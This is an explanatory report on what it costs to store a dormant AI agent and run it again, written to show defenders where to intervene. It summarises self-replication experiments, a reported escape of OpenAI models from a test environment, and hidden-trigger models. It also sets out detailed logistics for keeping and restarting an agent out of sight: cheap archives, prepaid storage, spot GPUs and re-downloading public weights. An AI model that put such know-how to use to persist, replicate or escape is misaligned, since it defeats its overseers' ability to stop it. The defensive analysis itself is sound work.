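# What it costs to store a dormant AI agent and to run it again, and where defenders should intervene

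## What a dormant AI agent consists of

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. The model reads the situation, picks an action such as running a command or sending a message, then reads the result and picks the next action. People and companies use agents to write software, answer email and do research. Like any program, an agent can stop and start again later. While stopped, it is a set of files, which cost little to keep. Starting it again takes specialised chips or an account with a company that owns them, and both cost money. Defenders who worry about agents that nobody controls can therefore act while the files are in storage or when a person or another program tries to run them. The better time to act depends first on what the files are.

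### Weights, harness and agent state

The largest files hold the model's weights, or parameters. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes a language model as essentially an enormous collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model can predict and produce text, and developers then save them as ordinary files. The files' total size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 27 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 54 gigabytes (GB).

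A model on its own only turns text into more text. The harness is the software that lets it act. It passes text to the model, carries out the commands the model produces, and gives the model the results for the next step. Harnesses are often public, and users can swap one for another. The model card of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a very large Chinese model released in July 2026, recommends the company's own harness, but on Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark the model scored 72.9 with that harness and 73.7 with a competitor's. A harness can also be very simple. The programmer Georgi Gerganov, in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, described coding almost daily with a 27-billion-parameter model on a personal machine, using a stripped-down harness and a short prompt.

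Agent state distinguishes one agent from another. It consists of the agent's instructions, memory files, task records, and the keys and passwords it uses. State has to be stored separately because ordinary use does not change the model's weights, so they hold no record of earlier requests. With Kimi K3, for example, the software that calls the model must send back the model's complete earlier messages, including its reasoning, each time in a longer exchange. Anything an agent has learned about its task is therefore stored as text outside the model. A holder who loses the state but keeps the weights has a general-purpose model with no task or history. If only the weights are lost, the holder can give the state to another model, although the agent may then be more or less capable than before.

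### Why a model on disk does nothing

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor multiplies numbers representing the text so far by the model's weights, layer by layer, and must reread every weight it uses. How fast it can read the weights therefore limits how fast the agent runs. A data-centre accelerator (a chip such as a GPU with a large amount of fast memory) can read its own memory at about two terabytes (TB) per second, which allows roughly 37 tokens a second for a 54 GB model answering a single request. A fast solid-state drive delivers perhaps 7 GB per second, or one token every eight seconds. One step by an agent can easily require a thousand tokens, which takes about half a minute from accelerator memory and more than two hours from the drive.

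Some large models read only part of their weights for each token, but this doesn't reduce the memory they need. Kimi K3 divides most of its weights into groups called experts and uses 16 of 896 for each token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are involved. At about four bits per parameter, the model reads a little over 50 GB per token, close to the figure for the small model at 16 bits. All the experts still have to be kept in memory that can be read quickly, because the selection changes from token to token.

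No processor is computing with files in storage, so a dormant copy cannot keep time, check the network or wait for a signal. Strictly speaking, it cannot reactivate itself. A person, another running agent, or a scheduled job that the agent set up before it stopped must retrieve the files and start them. A scheduled job needs a running machine, which its owner can inspect.

Researchers who test whether AI systems can copy themselves also look for both the model and the agent software. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, counted a copy only if both were running on the target device and responding to queries. Moving the files was one of the test's four milestones, and two others involved installing and starting the software.

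### Two kinds of agent and three reference cases

An own-weights agent holds the weights it runs on and needs hardware that can load them, while a hosted-model agent holds only its state and harness and pays a provider for the model's output. Pan and colleagues left models such as OpenAI's o1 out of their tests because a copied agent would still depend on OpenAI's server and would stop when OpenAI switched it off.

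The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* (March 2026) takes as its example of a hosted-model agent one built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular early in 2026. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. The essay allows about one megabyte (MB) for these files plus a history and a to-do list, compared with a terabyte for the weights of a large model. Anyone can download the framework itself. The essay therefore predicts that uncontrolled copying of hosted-model agents will arrive sooner than copying of weights, and will do less harm.

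Three reference cases cover the range.

| Reference case | What the holder keeps | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Large own-weights agent | 2.8 trillion parameters at about 4 bits each, plus state | 1.56 TB |
| Small own-weights agent | 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each, plus state | about 54 GB |
| Hosted-model agent | State only; the harness is public | a few MB |

The large case is Kimi K3. Willison (2026) put its files on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, at 1.56 TB on the day of release. Storing 2.8 trillion parameters at four bits each would take 1.4 TB. Moonshot's number format also stores a scaling factor for every block of 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1.49 TB. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that the company keeps at higher precision.

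Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the example for the small case. Willison gave its size as 55.6 GB. This is slightly more than 27 billion parameters would take up, because the model has 27.8 billion, according to its listing on Ollama, a service that distributes models for use on personal computers. He also ran a compressed version of 16.8 GB, or just under five bits per weight. Such compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but the smallest usable copy of a model can be much smaller than the official one.

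A few megabytes is a generous allowance for the hosted case. Kimi K3 can take in about a million tokens at once, which is about 4 MB of English text at roughly four characters per token. The large case is nearly 400,000 times that size, and the small case is more than 13,000 times that size.

The two kinds describe what an agent holds at a given time, and an agent can change from one to the other. With enough hardware, a hosted-model agent could download an open-weight model and stop paying for output. It can also switch providers. When Willison wrote about Kimi K3's release, seven providers were already selling access to the model through a single marketplace.

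### Public weights need no storage

If an own-weights agent runs on an unmodified open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download, its holder can delete the weights and download them again later, as long as some site still hosts them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory tests in which agents had to copy a model from one machine to another. In a minority of the successful runs, the agent instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, without being prompted to.

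While dormant, an agent that runs its own copy of unmodified Kimi K3 can take up as little storage as one that uses a hosted model. It needs to store only its state, because the weights are available elsewhere. This does not reduce the cost of running it, since the full 1.56 TB of weights must be loaded back into accelerator memory before the agent can act.

Changes to the weights are scarce too, and their size depends on how the owner made them. Further training that alters every weight produces a new set of files as large as the first. A common and cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each of many weight matrices. For a matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, the correction is the product of two thin matrices that together hold *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*, where *r* is a small number the trainer chooses. With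 *r* = 16 and a square matrix 7,168 numbers wide, the width of Kimi K3's main internal layers, the correction holds about 229,000 numbers, less than half of one per cent of the matrix's 51 million.

Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers. A thief or an escaped agent with a copy could not download the weights again, so either would have to store every byte. Deleting that copy could remove the only one outside the developer's control, whereas deleting a copy of plain Kimi K3 would achieve little because the weights can be downloaded again.

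### Dormant copies and hidden triggers

Writers on AI safety also use the language of sleep for a model trained, on purpose or by accident, to behave normally until a certain phrase, date or situation appears in its input, and then to behave badly. Unlike a dormant agent, such a model is running. Its weights are in accelerator memory, somebody is paying for the hardware, and users may be talking to it all day. To find the hidden trigger, defenders have to study the model's behaviour, inner workings or training data. These methods do not help them find an archive that nobody has opened for a year. For that, they need inventories of stored files and checks on who rents hardware or buys model output. A dormant copy may also contain a hidden trigger, but neither problem implies the other.

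### How real the threat is

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a dormant copy reactivating in the wild without a person deciding to run it. The existing evidence covers only parts of that process. In tests by Pan and colleagues, 11 of 32 AI systems made a running copy of themselves on a device they could reach. Air and colleagues added the step of breaking into the target machine. Their work also included something close to dormancy. They saved snapshots of machines on which an agent had installed a copy, loaded the snapshots later, and found that the copies could attack further targets. However, the researchers saved and loaded the snapshots themselves, and they had told the agents to replicate.

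More recent tests used cheaper hardware. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that models under 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026). One experiment ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes. Anthropic expects there to be agents outside human control in future, but The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026) quotes it as saying that this prediction goes beyond its experiments. Outside experts disagreed about how much weight to give the prediction. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible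 to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw a hint of exaggeration by a vendor, while Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said of the likelihood that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". The dispute was about agents that spread while running, and nobody in it had evidence about agents that stop, wait and return.

Incidents outside the laboratory have so far involved models that their own developers were running. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts such events into four types and finds that AI systems have already broken into other organisations' systems and out of their own confinement, while full escape remains hypothetical. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face. This case also includes the closest event on record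 to a reactivation. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in a later test found material that earlier runs had left in a shared system and used it to regain access, so something like agent state had outlasted the agents that produced it. But OpenAI had started the later run itself, on a different model, and no stored copy was restarted. The company afterwards moved the weights of the main model involved into restricted storage, which made them a dormant copy, though one under its developer's control.

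The lack of a documented case is weaker evidence than it may seem. After incidents in its own security tests, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts (records of model activity). But a stored copy generates no transcripts, and if someone later ran an open-weight model on rented hardware, Anthropic would not have the record.

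## What it costs to keep the files, and why stored copies lapse

A stored copy produces no transcripts, but unless its holder owns the disk, somebody receives a bill for the space. At Amazon's cheapest rate, storing the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 costs only about $18.50 a year. A copy can still be lost if a payment fails, an account goes unused, a service closes or the holder loses a decryption key.

### How an archive bill is built

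Cloud providers charge a monthly rate for each gigabyte stored, and the rate depends mainly on how often the customer expects to read the files. Ordinary object storage, which companies use for websites and working data, returns a file in a fraction of a second. Archival storage, for files that customers rarely read, costs roughly a twentieth as much. Amazon's and Microsoft's archives take hours to return a file, though Google's takes milliseconds. Barking Iguana's blog post *Choosing an S3 Storage Class for Cold Archives* (2026) attributes the low price of Amazon's archive to slow, tape-class hardware, on which Amazon schedules each retrieval as a job.

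Amazon, Google and Microsoft charge similar rates for archive storage. Amazon's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* lists Deep Archive, its cheapest class, at $0.00099 per GB-month. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists its Archive class at $0.000001644 per gigabyte-hour, or about $0.0012 per GB-month for a month of 730 hours. Microsoft's rates vary with region and contract. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, put Microsoft's Archive rate at about $0.00099 per GB-month in May 2026, for files kept in a single data centre in the eastern United States.

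The table applies these rates to the two reference cases that include weights, and includes ordinary storage for comparison. The ordinary storage rates for Amazon and Microsoft come from Barking Iguana and CloudZero.

| Storage class | Price per GB-month | Minimum period | Large case (1,561 GB), monthly | Large case, yearly | Small case (54 GB), monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Deep Archive | $0.00099 | 180 days | $1.55 | $18.50 | 5 cents |
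| Google Archive | $0.0012 | 365 days | $1.87 | $22.50 | 6 cents |
| Microsoft Archive | about $0.00099 | 180 days | $1.55 | $18.50 | 5 cents |
| Amazon Standard | about $0.023 | none | $35.90 | $431 | $1.24 |
| Google Standard | $0.020 | none | $31.20 | $375 | $1.08 |
| Microsoft Hot | about $0.018 | none | $28.10 | $337 | 97 cents |

Real invoices would be about 7 per cent lower because all three companies bill in binary gigabytes of 2³⁰ bytes, which are slightly larger than the decimal gigabytes usually used for file sizes. The large case comes to 1,454 binary gigabytes, so Amazon would charge about $1.44 a month. For extra safety, customers can spread an archive over several regions. Google charges about $0.0030 per GB-month for this, two and a half times its single-region rate.

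At Amazon's rate, storing the hosted-model agent's four megabytes of state costs about five thousandths of a cent a year. For files this small, fixed overheads matter more than size. Amazon adds 40 KB of chargeable data to each archived file, according to AWS's *Amazon S3*. CloudZero reports that, in accounts opened since July 2026, Microsoft bills any archived file smaller than 128 KB as 128 KB. If the 50 KB that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another were split into ten files, Amazon would bill for 450 KB and Microsoft for about 1.3 MB, but the yearly charge would still be far below one cent.

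Archive classes have a minimum storage period, and a customer who deletes a file sooner still owes for the rest of it. Microsoft Azure's *Massively scalable and secure object storage* gives the example of a file that is deleted after 120 days but billed for the full 180 days. Storing the large case and then deleting it early would therefore cost at least about $9 at Amazon and $22.50 at Google. Providers collect the remainder when the customer deletes the file, so the customer doesn't need the full amount at the start.

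Putting the files into storage costs very little. Amazon charges nothing for data arriving from the internet, but providers do charge for each request. Google charges 5 cents per 1,000 uploads to its Archive class, and a resumable upload of a whole file counts as one, so a model split into 100 files would cost half a cent to upload. Barking Iguana gives the same rate for moving files from Amazon's ordinary storage into Deep Archive. Retrieval and egress fees are much higher, but the holder pays them only when reactivating the agent.

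A customer paying any of these sums to store a dormant copy would not be unusual. Barking Iguana gives the example of a financial company that must keep 50 TB of records for seven years, at $594 a year for storage alone. The large reference case takes up about one thirty-second of that space.

### Disks and tapes that the holder owns

A holder who buys a disk pays once instead of monthly. *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* (Kretzschmar, 2026) compares eight years of receipts for external hard drives. A 20 TB model that cost $249.99 in November 2024 was on sale for $549.99 two years later, which is $27.50 per terabyte before tax. At that price, enough space for Kimi K3 costs $43, about as much as 28 months in Amazon's archive. In 2024 the same space cost $19.50, or about a year of archiving at today's rate. Kimi K3 would take up only 8 per cent of the drive, and the small case fits on a memory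 stick. A holder who needs a new drive has to buy the whole thing, but one who already has enough free space on a drive pays nothing extra.

Tape is cheaper than disk per terabyte, but a tape drive costs thousands of dollars. AWS claims that Deep Archive costs significantly less than keeping data on a company's own tapes. Amazon has an interest in saying so, but the claim is easy to believe for a single model, because a holder saving $18.50 a year would need more than 160 years to recover the price of a $3,000 drive.

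Owned media also need someone to remember where the disk is, copy it to a new one before it fails, and plug it in when the files are needed. An agent running elsewhere cannot fetch files from an unplugged disk unless it persuades or pays someone to connect it. Leaving the disk attached to a computer that stays on avoids this problem. But a small computer and disk drawing 15 watts use about 131 kilowatt-hours a year, which at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $22, more than Amazon charges to archive the large case.

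### What the 2026 shortage has done to storage prices

Drives have become expensive because companies building AI data centres are buying so many of them. Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, reported in September that hard drives and solid-state drives had both doubled in price. Prices have risen more steeply for the large drives that data centres use. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* (2026) gives figures from VDURA, a storage vendor. A 30 TB hard drive went from $495 in the third quarter of 2025 to $1,216 in August 2026, and a 30 TB solid-state drive went from $3,460 to $22,600 in about a year. VDURA sells systems that combine both kinds of drive and has revised its past figures once, but Tom's Hardware found that the general direction matched independent data.

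Even people who can afford hard drives may not be able to buy them. Seagate and Western Digital have told investors that their high-capacity drives are sold out through 2027, so buyers without a long-term contract pay a premium or go without. 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage* reports that the Internet Archive and Wikimedia are among those struggling to find drives or paying extremely high prices for them.

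Some smaller cloud providers have passed on part of the increase. Storadera, a European storage company, raised its price from €7 to €7.95 per terabyte-month in August 2026. In *Storadera Updates S3 Pricing* (Kannisto, 2026), its chief executive explained that large hard drives had more than tripled in price over the past year. Akave's *The Storage Squeeze*, a blog post from a competing provider, lists Wasabi, Backblaze and EverPure as also raising prices.

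The three big clouds have not raised their archive rates by a comparable amount so far. The biggest customers are probably better protected from the shortage because they buy under contract. Tom's Hardware reports that Western Digital had firm orders from its seven largest customers when it announced in February that it was sold out for 2026. So the shortage has made buying disks much more expensive but has barely changed the price of a cloud archive. Even if Amazon tripled its archive rate, the large case would cost only $56 a year.

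### Paying in advance and paying once

Somebody has to pay a monthly bill for as long as the copy stays in storage. With prepaid hosting, the customer can postpone this by depositing money for the host to draw on or by buying a term of several years. At Amazon's archive rate, $200 would cover the large case for nearly 11 years and the small case for about 300.

Time limits on the account or the credit often come first. AWS gives new customers up to $200 in credits, but the free plan lasts six months and the credits expire 12 months after the account opens. Microsoft discounts storage for customers who commit to blocks of at least 100 TB for one or three years. A 100 TB block holds more than 60 copies of Kimi K3 and costs about $1,000 a year in the archive class after the 17 per cent discount that CloudZero reports.

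Pay-once storage is meant to remove the problem. The customer pays a single fee that has to cover all later storage costs. The fee required depends on the yearly cost, the interest the money earns and how storage prices change.

Suppose that the first yearly bill, *C*, falls due in a year's time, that each later bill is smaller than the one before by a fraction *g*, and that money in the fund earns interest at a yearly rate *r*. The bill in year *t* is then *C*(1 − *g*)^(*t* − 1). To pay it, the fund needs that amount divided by (1 + *r*)^*t* today. Adding up these amounts for every future year gives a geometric series with a simple total:

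Present value = *C* / (*r* + *g*)

The total is finite only if *r* + *g* is greater than zero. If storage prices rise faster than the fund earns interest, no single payment can cover storage forever. The next table uses Amazon's archive rate, so *C* is $18.50 for the large case and 64 cents for the small one.

| Interest rate *r* | Yearly fall in prices *g* | Years of current cost to pay up front | Large case | Small case |
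|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 7 | $132 | $4.60 |
| 4% | 0% | 25 | $463 | $16 |
| 4% | −3% (prices rise) | 100 | $1,850 | $64 |
| 0% | 0.5% | 200 | $3,700 | $128 |
| 4% | −5% (prices rise) | no finite sum | none | none |

The row with 0 per cent interest matches the assumption behind Arweave, a decentralised network that has sold permanent storage for a single fee since 2018. Part of each fee goes into an endowment that pays operators to hold the data in later years. Arweave's designers set the fee to cover 200 years of storage at current cost, and they count on costs falling by at least 0.5 per cent a year. The two figures express the same assumption, because *C* / 0.005 is 200*C*. The fee also pays for several copies of each file, so Arweave's price would differ from the table's figures. Storing a few megabytes of agent state for 200 years at Amazon's rate costs about one cent.

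Recent disk prices have not fallen by even half a per cent a year, though that rate looks very cautious beside their long history of decline. Kretzschmar paid $18.00 per terabyte in November 2018 and $11.11 in October 2023, a fall of more than 9 per cent a year. By November 2026 the price was $27.50, which makes the change over the whole eight years a rise of about 5 per cent a year. This is one person's record of consumer drives, and it ends during a shortage, so the same calculation could show a fall again in a few years.

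Archive list prices better reflect what a dormant copy costs, and they have mostly stayed flat. Microsoft's archive storage launched at $0.002 per GB-month, and in August 2019 the company cut prices by up to half in some regions, according to Microsoft Azure's *Cloud storage now more affordable*. Today's rate of about $0.00099 suggests that this cut accounts for almost the whole fall. Google's Archive class costs $0.0012 in a single region, the same price that SiliconANGLE reported when Google introduced it. Google has also raised some prices. An older edition of Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists changes made in October 2022 and April 2023, including a rise from $0.010 to $0.015 for data stored across several regions in Nearline, a class for data read about once a month. Inflation makes a flat price cheaper relative to wages and other goods, but that doesn't help a fund that earns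 no interest.

An endowment of this kind can still last a long time after its central assumption has failed. Suppose a file's owner paid for 200 years of storage in November 2024, and the cost of storing it has since risen by a factor of 2.2, as the price of Kretzschmar's drives did. After two years of payments, the endowment would hold enough for about 198 more years at the old cost, or 90 years at the new one. A bigger weakness is that Arweave holds its endowment in its own token. If the token lost nine-tenths of its value against the cost of drives, the endowment would last nine years instead of 90.

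### Unpaid bills

Hardware failure rarely destroys files in a large cloud. AWS designs its archive for a durability of 99.999999999 per cent, which means a given file has about one chance in 100 billion of being lost in a year. The account is much more likely to lapse, because a dormant agent cannot read a payment reminder or replace an expired card.

Payment cards usually expire after three to five years, so a charge for an archive that nobody looks after will probably fail within that time. The provider then sends reminders, suspends the account and eventually closes it. Even an unpaid charge of $1.55 can start this process.

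A stored copy can outlast its last successful payment by several months. Under policies published by 2025, Amazon lets a customer reopen a closed account for 90 days and then permanently deletes its contents, while Microsoft keeps data for 30 to 90 days after a cloud subscription ends. These periods begin only once the account has closed, after weeks of reminders and suspension. Without an upgrade, an Amazon account on the free plan closes after six months, so its files last about nine months at most, including the 90 days.

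### Unused accounts

Free accounts can't lapse for nonpayment, but many have an inactivity rule. Since December 2023, Google has reserved the right to delete a personal account, including its stored files, if nobody has used it for two years. Microsoft requires personal account owners to sign in at least once every two years. Dropbox may delete a free account after 12 months without activity.

These rules mainly affect hosted-model agents, because free accounts are usually too small for weights. Google's traditional free allowance of 15 GB cannot hold even the compressed 16.8 GB version of Qwen3.6-27B, but it could hold the state of several thousand agents. Anyone looking after a copy can keep it from lapsing by signing in once, which restarts the inactivity period. Google's rule covers only personal accounts, so a company's forgotten archive can remain as long as the company pays its cloud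 bill.

### Services that close or change

A provider can end a storage service while customers are still using it. Amazon announced in July 2022 that it would shut Amazon Drive, its consumer file-storage service, and did so at the end of 2023. Customers had about 17 months to move their files. That was plenty of time for anyone who read their email, but a dormant copy whose holder had died, gone to prison or lost interest would have disappeared with the service.

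Smaller changes can remove a copy with less warning. Backblaze, an American backup company, stopped backing up folders that customers also synchronise with services such as Dropbox or OneDrive, so a customer who thought there were two copies of a folder had only one. ITdaily's *After RAM and PCs* reported that customers could have learned of the change only from the software's update notes. Backblaze replied that synchronisation services often leave only references to files on the customer's disk, which makes the files hard to back up.

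### Lost decryption keys

Holders often encrypt what they store. A holder who loses the key can no longer use the archive but is still billed for storing it. A cloud provider can manage the key for the customer, but somebody must still keep paying for the key and avoid deleting it. Amazon charges $1 a month for such a key, about two-thirds of the archive bill for the large case. When a customer asks Amazon to delete a key, the company waits between 7 and 30 days, after which nobody, including Amazon, can decrypt the data.

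An agent's saved state often includes keys and passwords, which complicates storage. If the only copy of the decryption key is among the files it encrypts, the holder cannot open them. Access keys and login credentials also expire on their own schedules, which can lock the holder out of an otherwise intact archive.

### Which losses are final

A lapse is permanent only if no other copy of the files exists, which is most likely for agent state, retrained weights and weights stolen from a closed model.

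Keeping more than one copy improves the odds that one survives. Suppose, for illustration, that an untended archive has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing each year. A single archive then has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years. With two archives that lapse independently, the chance that at least one lasts is 58 per cent. That chance is lower if the accounts holding them depend on the same card, email address or person, because a single failure, such as an expired card, can end both.

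## The compute needed to run the agent again

To reactivate a stored copy, a person or program has to retrieve the files, move them to a machine with enough fast memory, start the model and restore its state. For Kimi K3, the large reference case, these one-off steps cost about $180. Running the model afterwards costs about $74 an hour in rent, so two and a half hours cost about as much as the reactivation.

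### From archive to first action

The table follows the large case from Amazon's Deep Archive to 16 rented H200s, Nvidia data-centre chips with 141 GB of memory each.

| Step | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Request the archive | up to 12 hours (standard) or 48 hours (bulk) | $31 or $4 |
| Keep the temporary copy | one day | $1.20 |
| Move the files out of Amazon | 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, 3.5 hours at 1 gigabit | $131 |
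| Rent 16 H200s | minutes, or far longer if none are free | $74 an hour from here on |
| Load the weights and start the server | 13 minutes | $16 |
| Restore the agent state | seconds | under a cent |
| Take a first step of 1,000 tokens | 1 minute | $1.22 |

According to AWS's *Understanding archive retrieval options*, standard retrieval from Deep Archive typically finishes within 12 hours and bulk retrieval within 48, and there is no faster option. The size of the model hardly affects the wait, because AWS can restore one to two petabytes a day for a single customer. Standard retrieval costs $0.02 per GB and bulk retrieval costs $0.0025 per GB. AWS also charges for each request, which adds about a cent for Kimi K3's 96 files. The restored files are a temporary copy, which AWS bills at the ordinary storage rate while continuing to charge for the archive.

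Egress is the largest one-off cost. Security Boulevard's *AWS Data Transfer Costs* (2026) gives Amazon's rate as $0.09 per GB for the first 10 TB a month, which comes to $140 for the large case, or $131 after the free 100 GB each month. As with storage, real invoices would be about 7 per cent lower.

Some customers pay less or nothing. Amazon does not charge for moving files to its own machines in the same region, even when a different account owns them. But its on-demand price for an H100, the H200's predecessor, is $2.96 an hour above the market median. With a similar gap on 16 H200s, the extra charge would exceed the $131 saved in less than three hours. Amazon also waives egress fees for customers who move all their data elsewhere, if they follow its process for leaving.

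A holder who kept the weights on a disk at home avoids both fees but has to upload the weights, which takes almost three days at 50 megabits per second. For unmodified Kimi K3, the holder can skip the archive and download the weights from Hugging Face, which reduces the one-off cost to about $17.

If the holder rents the accelerators before copying the files onto them, the holder also pays rent during the transfer, about $26 at 10 gigabits per second and $256 at 1 gigabit per second. The holder can instead copy the files beforehand to ordinary storage near the accelerators, which costs about a dollar a day.

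### A measured start

The start-up figures come from a user who ran Kimi K3 on 16 H200s across two machines in July 2026 and posted a report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. The server took 13 minutes and 2 seconds to become ready. Loading the weights took 669 seconds of that, at about 2.3 GB per second. Most of the rest was spent connecting the machines, preparing the chips' calculations and warming up. A first start would probably take longer, because the operating system still had some of the files in memory from a recent read.

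Once running, the server took about half a second to start answering a short prompt. It then produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request, so a step of 1,000 tokens took about a minute. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to about 147 tokens a second and was still climbing.

The user failed several times before getting the model to run. The first attempts used vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. It put 130 GB of weights on each chip instead of the expected 98, which left almost no room for anything else. Doubling the number of chips barely reduced the amount on each one, which suggested a fault in the software. A second program, SGLang, worked after two changes to its setup. At $74 an hour, eight hours of failed attempts would cost $590, more than three times the cost of the rest of the reactivation. Someone who had done it before, or an agent able to solve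 such problems quickly, would avoid most of this cost. The user's report also dates from the week Moonshot released the weights, and the software has improved since.

Restoring the state takes seconds, because the harness only has to read a few megabytes of text and send the relevant part to the model. But a very long history might not fit in the chips' memory. On the 16 H200s, the weights took up about 103 GB of each chip's memory, and the server set aside about 8 GB per chip for intermediate results for every token the model has read. This was enough for 308,608 tokens in total, less than a third of the million that Kimi K3 can take in. An agent whose history reached the model's limit would need different settings, more chips or a shortened history.

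### Which chips can hold the model

The chips' combined memory has to exceed the size of the weights by a good margin. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* lists a minimum of eight GB300s for Nvidia hardware, or eight of AMD's MI355X or MI350X. Each GB300 has 288 GB, so eight have about 2.3 TB. A user's summary on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page gives a minimum of 16 for the B200, a slightly older Nvidia chip, because a machine with eight has just under the 1.56 TB needed.

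The rental prices in this section are the median on-demand rates for November 2026 from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks posted rates at 75 providers. This section uses the B300 in place of the GB300, which is the same generation of chip.

| Chip | Memory | Median price per GPU-hour | Chips for Kimi K3 | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | $9.32 | 8 | $74.56 |
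| B200 | 180 GB | $7.99 | 16 | $127.84 |
| H200 | 141 GB | $4.61 | 16 | $73.76 |
| H100 | 80 GB | $3.92 | about 24 | $94.08 |
| A100 | 80 GB | $1.94 | about 24 | $46.56 |

The H100 and A100 counts are calculated rather than taken from a tested setup. The weights alone would fill about 20 of either chip, more than the eight that a data-centre machine usually holds. The A100 row shows a low price, but the chip is two generations older than the B300 and would probably run the model more slowly than the H200s did. Its median price also covers both 80 GB cards and cheaper 40 GB ones.

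Eight B300s cost about the same per hour as 16 H200s and should be much faster. H200s have no circuits for Kimi K3's four-bit number format, so they must convert the weights to a larger format as they calculate. The user who ran the test blamed this conversion for the low speed. Passing results between 16 chips in two machines probably slowed the model too. According to the summary of hardware options, vLLM's developers reached 118 tokens a second per user on GB300s. They raised this to 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together.

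Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more accelerators, which is far more than any of these minimums. Sixty-four B300s would cost about $600 an hour. The recommendation is meant for companies that serve many customers, and a single agent can run on the minimum.

### Why one chip has so many prices

IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists published on-demand prices from $1.99 to $12.29 an hour per H100. The highest was Microsoft's price per chip for an eight-chip machine. Amazon charged $6.88 and Google $11.06.

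Part of the price gap comes from what the customer gets with the chip. Cloud companies offer H100s in several versions, some on ordinary expansion cards and others in machines with fast links between the chips. Expensive listings often include better networking, more ordinary memory and technical support. On marketplaces, independent owners rent out hardware they aren't using, often one card at a time. IntuitionLabs found single H100s on one marketplace from about $1.68. One such card is enough for the small case, but the large case needs many chips joined by a fast network.

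Customers also pay less if they accept interruptions. Providers sell spare capacity at a discounted "spot" price and take the machine back when another customer will pay more. For chips of the H100 and H200 generation, Sarı found a typical spot discount of 46 per cent, which would bring 16 H200s down to about $40 an hour. An interrupted agent loses only the step in progress and the quarter of an hour needed to load the weights again, because its history is already saved as text.

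A long contract lowers the price too. Google's three-year commitment costs $4.86 per H100-hour, less than half its on-demand rate. For B300s, the median reserved price was $5.02 per GPU-hour, against $9.32 on demand. But the customer has to commit to a large total. A year of eight B300s at the reserved median costs about $352,000, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* notes that such contracts typically require a quarter of the money in advance. An agent that needs only a few hours of computing would spend less at the on-demand rate.

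Providers have room to discount because owning a chip costs them much less than the rent they charge. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in July 2026 that an H100 costs a large cloud company $1.17 an hour and an H200 $1.22 (*DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*). The median H100 rent is more than three times the H100's estimated cost. IntuitionLabs puts the purchase price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, which equals 9 to 14 months of constant use at the median rent. A buyer would also have to pay for electricity and the rest of the machine.

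Posted prices also apply only if a chip is available. In Sarı's snapshot of 5 November, providers confirmed availability for only 30 per cent of H100 listings, 15 per cent of B200 listings and 10 per cent of B300 listings. Many of the others gave no stock status, so they weren't necessarily sold out. Someone who needs eight B300s in one machine may still have to wait, and the wait could easily be longer than Amazon's 12-hour retrieval time for the archive.

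### The small case on one chip

Qwen3.6-27B needs about 54 GB for its weights and fits on a single 80 GB A100, with about 25 GB left for working memory. Retrieving it from Deep Archive costs $1.08 at the standard rate. Transferring the files out of Amazon is free because they are smaller than its monthly allowance of 100 GB, and takes about seven minutes at 1 gigabit per second. The weights would then load into the chip's memory in 24 seconds at the speed of the H200 test. If the software takes five minutes to start, renting the chip for that time adds 16 cents, bringing the one-off cost to about $1.30.

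The chip then costs $1.94 an hour, or about $47 a day and $1,400 a month. It produces at most about 37 tokens a second for one request.

Standard retrieval of the small model's files from Deep Archive may still take 12 hours, the same as for a model almost 30 times the size. In ordinary storage, the small model costs only $1.24 a month to keep and can be running within 15 minutes.

### The hosted-model case

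To run a hosted-model agent again, its holder starts the harness on any cheap computer, points it at the saved state and sends the first request to a provider. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* (2026) lists $3.00 per million input tokens, $0.30 per million for recently processed input still in the company's cache, and $15.00 per million output tokens.

An OpenClaw agent's 50 KB of files come to about 12,500 tokens. Reading them costs just under 4 cents, and a first step of 1,000 tokens adds 1.5 cents, so restarting the agent costs about 5 cents. Even a history that filled Kimi K3's million-token limit would cost about $3 to read.

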